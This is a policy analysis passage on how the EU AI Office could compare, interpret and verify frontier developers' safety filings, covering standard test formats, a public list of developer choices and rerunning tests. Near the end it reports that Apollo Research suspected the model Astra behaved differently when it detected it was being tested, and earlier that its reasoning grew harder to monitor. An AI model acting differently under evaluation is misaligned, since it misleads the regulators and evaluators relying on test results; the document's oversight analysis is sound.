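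A standard format would help the AI Office most, because its few staff could spot an unusual result much faster if every company measured the same thing. But a fixed format can become outdated, and companies might do only the tests it asks for. The Office could reduce these problems by requiring a small common set of results and letting developers add others.

Outsiders would gain little from the format while the results stay in confidential reports. They would gain more if companies also used it in their system cards, though some results about biological weapons should stay secret. The recommendation to link each threshold to a named response is more promising for the public. A company could publish each threshold and its response without revealing how to get around its safeguards, and readers could then check whether it had announced the promised response when a model crossed the threshold.

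### Identifying the developers' choices

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that even comparable test results would leave out important evidence about developers' decisions on what counts as safe, when to stop testing and which mistakes they would rather make. Developers often present these decisions as technical necessities, so nobody holds them responsible for the choices.

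Her first example is OpenAI's decision to count refusals as successes in the GPT-6 Astra biology tests, which risked overestimating the model's ability rather than missing a danger. Her second is OpenAI's decision to release Astra although its reasoning had become harder to monitor. In the third, Anthropic did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Martino Lena thinks all three decisions may be defensible, but that a regulator should be able to see that they were choices.

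She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life when developers have to make such choices. Developers would match each of their decisions to a point on the list and explain the principle behind it, but they would remain free to decide as they liked. The Office could then see which companies consistently decided differently from the rest and ask them why.

The proposal would add less for two of the examples, which a careful reader could already find in OpenAI's own system card. For the refusals, the Code also requires developers to explain in the Model Report how they scored each test. The taxonomy would help most in cases like the third, where a company's decision about access might not appear under any test. It would also save the AI Office from having to find each choice in a document of several hundred pages.

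Developers could respond with standard phrases. If they all wrote that they had balanced safety and usefulness, the AI Office would have a complete set of entries but no new information. It would need to reject vague answers before other developers started copying them.

Even if the answers stayed confidential, a journalist or researcher could use a public list of questions to ask a company, point by point, what it had decided. If the answers were public too, this might be the most useful of the proposals relative to its security risk, because a company's reasons for preferring one kind of error usually reveal less to an attacker than its test results do. Martino Lena wants people outside the companies to be able to challenge the choices, which would be difficult if only the AI Office could read them.

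### Checking whether the filings are true

A filing can be clear and easy to compare with others but still be false. The nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote an open letter to the European Council, which Uuk summarises. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results.

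The AI Office might compare a developer's figure for computing power with the developer's records of hardware use or cloud bills, to see whether a model had stayed below the threshold for systemic risk. To check test results, it could use Article 92 to get access to the model and rerun a sample of the tests. If developers did not know which tests the Office would choose, even a few checks a year would make it riskier to exaggerate.

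Rerunning a test also has limits. A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, as Apollo Research suspected of Astra, and the AI Office's result could then be as misleading as the developer's. The Office also could not easily reconstruct a version of the model that existed only during training, so it would need logs or people who were there. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. This would address the problem directly but would require many more staff than the evaluation unit has.

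The letter also asks the Commission to follow up its requests, where necessary, with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removing models from the market. This would reveal more to the public than the requests have, because companies can answer requests privately, whereas people would notice if a widely used model disappeared from the European market.

Verification would be most useful to outsiders if the AI Office published the outcome. The Office could state that it had rerun some of the tests in a Model Report and got similar results, without disclosing the questions, the scores or anything about the safeguards. The public would then no longer have to rely entirely on the developer's word for the test results, though it still would not know whether the developer's standard of acceptable risk was a good one.
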